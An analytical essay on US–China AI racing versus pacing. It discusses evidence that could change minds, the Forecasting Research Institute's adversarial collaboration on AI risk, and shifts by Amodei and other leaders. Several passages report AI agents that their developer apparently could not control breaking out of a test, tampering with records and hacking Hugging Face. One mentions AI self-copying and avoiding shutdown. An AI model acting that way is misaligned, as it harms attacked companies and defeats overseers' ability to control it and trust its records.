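| How much worse is Chinese control? | An American leader uses AI to evade courts or elections, and nobody stops it | A dictatorship uses AI to survive a revolt that its own soldiers refuse to put down | Probably too late |
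| Can an agreement hold? | In a trial, inspectors find nine out of ten hidden training runs within three months | They miss half or more | Yes, if governments start soon |

The first threshold, ten months, is about halfway between the present gap and the 13-month lead that IFP estimates the United States would have from compute alone. If the lead grew that much, American labs would have more time to use for a slowdown. If it didn't grow, that would suggest that Chinese labs no longer need American models, so American labs would lose more of their lead if they slowed down alone. Washington is also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips, which could widen the gap too, so it would be hard to tell which policy was responsible. For the decision about pacing, though, whether the lead can survive a slowdown matters more than which policy made it larger.

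On IFP's figures, the American lead from compute falls to 6.5 months if China has a quarter of American compute, and distillation is also worth 6.5 months to Chinese labs. Amodei and his colleagues have made claims about chips that others can check. In the 2025 interview, Amodei said he thought China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come between 2026 and 2030. His timing will have been wrong if competitive Chinese chips arrive in large numbers by 2028. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. That claim will have been wrong if China closes the gap without that access.

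Finding a Chinese state project to build advanced AI would most clearly refute the view that nobody in China is racing. Not finding one would be weaker evidence that China isn't racing, since hawks can always suspect a hidden project. They should therefore decide in advance what signs a hidden project would leave, such as chips missing from known data centres or researchers who stop publishing, and count the absence of those signs as evidence against one.

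The alignment test requires two things because frequent failures alone don't show that waiting helps. A developer could let outsiders test a model, spend three more months on alignment, and then let them test it again with questions new to the model. If the failure rate halved, that would match, in proportion, the drop in risk from 40% to 20% that made pacing the better choice when alignment was hard. If the rate hardly fell, safety advocates would have to explain how a longer delay would help. Some would answer that this result shows the need for a much longer halt, which would be consistent if they already thought alignment nearly hopeless.

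In the verification trial, one team would try to hide training runs from another. The most pessimistic hawk in the illustrative calculation needed about a 61% chance that an agreement would hold. The trial's threshold of nine in ten is higher because cheating is easier to detect in a trial than in practice, and agreements also fail for reasons other than undetected cheating. Finding a hidden run within three months would leave about four months of the present lead to respond.

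American companies are already running a small trial of such inspections by inviting in outside evaluators. thezvi thinks the evaluators lack full access partly because even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to protect. If evaluators can't get full access at companies that invited them, inspectors will have a harder time getting it in a country that suspects them of spying.

The arrival date of AGI isn't in the table because news that it was near would alarm both sides. Several results in the third column might also move a safety advocate towards a treaty instead of a race. If Chinese chips caught up, for example, slowing down unilaterally would look worse, but winning the race would also look less likely.

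### An experiment in changing minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) looked for similar observations in a different debate, over whether AI will destroy humanity. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a fair test of their views. The study, published in March 2024, did not address China or racing, and its forecasts predate today's AI agents.

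The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were experts. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

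Their views hardly converged:

| | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. Even the drop in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. In the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and that three of them credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

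FRI measured how much the answer to each question should change a person's forecast and narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. The sceptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theoretical arguments, and the concerned said years of progress without one would reassure them.

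Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a fairly informative question could change one person's forecast. A concerned participant starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the forecast to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming answer to a different question, which would raise his forecast to 3.4%. Even if the concerned participant got the reassuring answer and the sceptic got the alarming one, the concerned participant would still be more worried.

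The concerned group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would seek power and whether people would develop more lethal technologies. Progress on many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI mattered little to the disagreement, although people discuss them constantly.

Longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. Their estimates of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust arguments with many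 steps, while the concerned tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

FRI suspects that no single question will do much to bring together people who disagree a great deal, because if one existed they would already disagree less. That seems too pessimistic. The couple with the car disagreed completely, but a mechanic could have settled the matter in an hour because they agreed about what a bad gearbox would mean. FRI's participants often disagreed about what an answer would mean, but in some disputes over racing the two sides seem to agree on this. For example, if distillation ends and the gap between American and Chinese models stays the same, a hawk and a safety advocate can both see that Chinese labs need American models less than many people had thought.

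Large differences in probability estimates may not matter much for policy. One sceptic told FRI that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warrants the same response as a 25% chance. Someone who thinks this way could support a safety advocate's policy while considering catastrophe much less likely.

The study had only 22 participants, many of whom came through the funder's contacts, so it can't show how most people would respond. Many of its questions won't have answers until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face resembles what the METR question describes, but breaking out of a test and tampering with records doesn't show that agents can copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

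FRI has since worked on a related project that builds trees of conditional forecasts to find the early events from which experts would learn the most about AI risk. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) examine whether participants in such projects found the effort worthwhile. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of China hawks and safety advocates. One would be easy to design, since participants could forecast each row of the table above and say how each answer would affect their view of pacing.

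### What changed Amodei's mind

In a *ChinaTalk* interview published on 5 February 2025 (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said that if the United States slowed itself down, China would jump ahead, and he called that argument against AI legislation "absolutely correct". He hoped that export controls would create some room, and he suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months on safety. He was sceptical about cooperation with China, though he thought that treaties might make things 10% safer and that governments should take the 10%.

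He also said that a truly convincing demonstration that AI was an imminent danger to human civilisation might change the situation. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to develop that evidence, and he expected to learn a lot within a year and a half.

Nineteen months later, faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. He wrote that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a forecast based on an attack that did little harm, so it falls short of the demonstration he had asked for in 2025. But the slowdown he now wants is also less than the pause he rejected then.

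His argument changed much less than his conclusion. In both years he wanted chip controls and thought the United States could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. He changed his estimate of the danger, in response to the kind of event he had said would matter. But his new position is harder to carry out. In 2025 he imagined using up a quarter of a two-year lead. A quarter of today's seven to nine months is about 53 to 68 days, close to the shortest wait he now proposes before a new model is allowed to help build the next. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that is longer than the whole lead.

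If outside testers find in September 2027 that no model could take over the internet in the way he forecast, he should worry less. The absence of an actual takeover would be weaker evidence, because companies have tightened their controls since July.

### Others who moved, and some who didn't

Sam Altman moved further from his earlier public position. In May 2025, he asked senators for regulation that wouldn't slow his company down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September 2026 he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027 over safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). The obvious explanation is the attack on Hugging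 Face, which OpenAI's agents had carried out, but these accounts don't quote him giving it as his reason. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but this was a smaller change for him because he had signed the call for a pause in 2023.

It is easier to find politicians who are newly concerned about AI than hawkish ones who now want to slow down. In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic risks such as AI-designed biological weapons. In November, Senator John Hickenlooper wanted to race China but regulate frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, according to *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026). He also doubted that AI needs "unlimited" self-improvement. A hawk can support Thune's bill or Hickenlooper's regulation without giving up the race.

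Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn as scheduled speakers at an event alongside Casar and Sanders. The lineup suggests an unusual coalition, but speaking there doesn't show that Bannon or Blackburn has changed position on China.

Trump did not change his position in September. He called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and blamed a Chinese "conspiracy" for the public backlash, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sacks told companies frightened by their unreleased models that slowing down was their decision and that he would support it. By late November, Trump was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. He gave no new evidence for this change, which followed a summit, so diplomacy may explain it better than anything he had learned about AI. Bessent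 likewise came to favour more cooperation with China without accepting a slower pace.

It is just as hard to find a prominent safety advocate who came to support racing in 2025 or 2026. The AI Futures Project is now open to starting with American rules, which shows that beliefs about the lead can change safety advocates' positions, but the group did not move towards racing.

In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that many in the mainstream media dismissed safety warnings as speculation until agents that OpenAI couldn't control hacked a real company, Hugging Face. This fits what FRI's sceptics had said three years earlier about demonstrations and theories. But Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, replies that he wasn't surprised to see models hack when told to, and that he sees a very big jump from there to human extinction. Someone who already expected such incidents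 learns little from another one of the same size.

### Interests and distrust

Self-interest is one explanation for who changed their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A company in front has less to lose from a slower race. Anthropic's position was weaker in early 2025, when Amodei was more sceptical of slowing down, so the timing fits Karpf's explanation about as well as it fits Amodei's own.

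Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks Amodei is mostly honest and notes that he wanted safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. If Anthropic fell well behind and Amodei still wanted binding limits, self-interest would be a poor explanation for his position, but if he dropped them, Karpf would have been right to be suspicious. The evidence about Altman's motives is already mixed. Delaying a listing is expensive, which suggests sincerity, but a company whose agents have just attacked another company also has good reason to look responsible.

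Distrust of whoever gains from a warning may explain more about the people who didn't change their minds. The Defense Department answered the calls for a slowdown with a graphic promising "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Leavy (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On the left, Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a performance that executives and officials use to justify an unpopular technology.

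That is partly reasonable. Suppose a hawk thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. He also thinks Anthropic would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe, because alarm is good for the company. An alarm from Anthropic should then raise his estimate only to about 14%. If he trusts a government laboratory to catch real dangers just as often but raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, the same warning from it should raise his estimate to 50%. He can rationally respond very differently to identical warnings if he has good grounds for judging the two sources so differently.

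In FRI's study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers suggests that they have learned something important. A few respected hawks who examined the evidence and came to support pacing might therefore persuade other hawks more than another essay by Amodei would.

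Safety advocates have similar reasons to doubt claims about China, such as Altman's 2017 warning of a Chinese AGI project. If the White House or an American lab announced that Beijing had begun one, many safety advocates would assume it was another sales pitch. Satellite images of the site, chip records and names of researchers who had moved there would be harder to dismiss, because people who distrust the government could check them.
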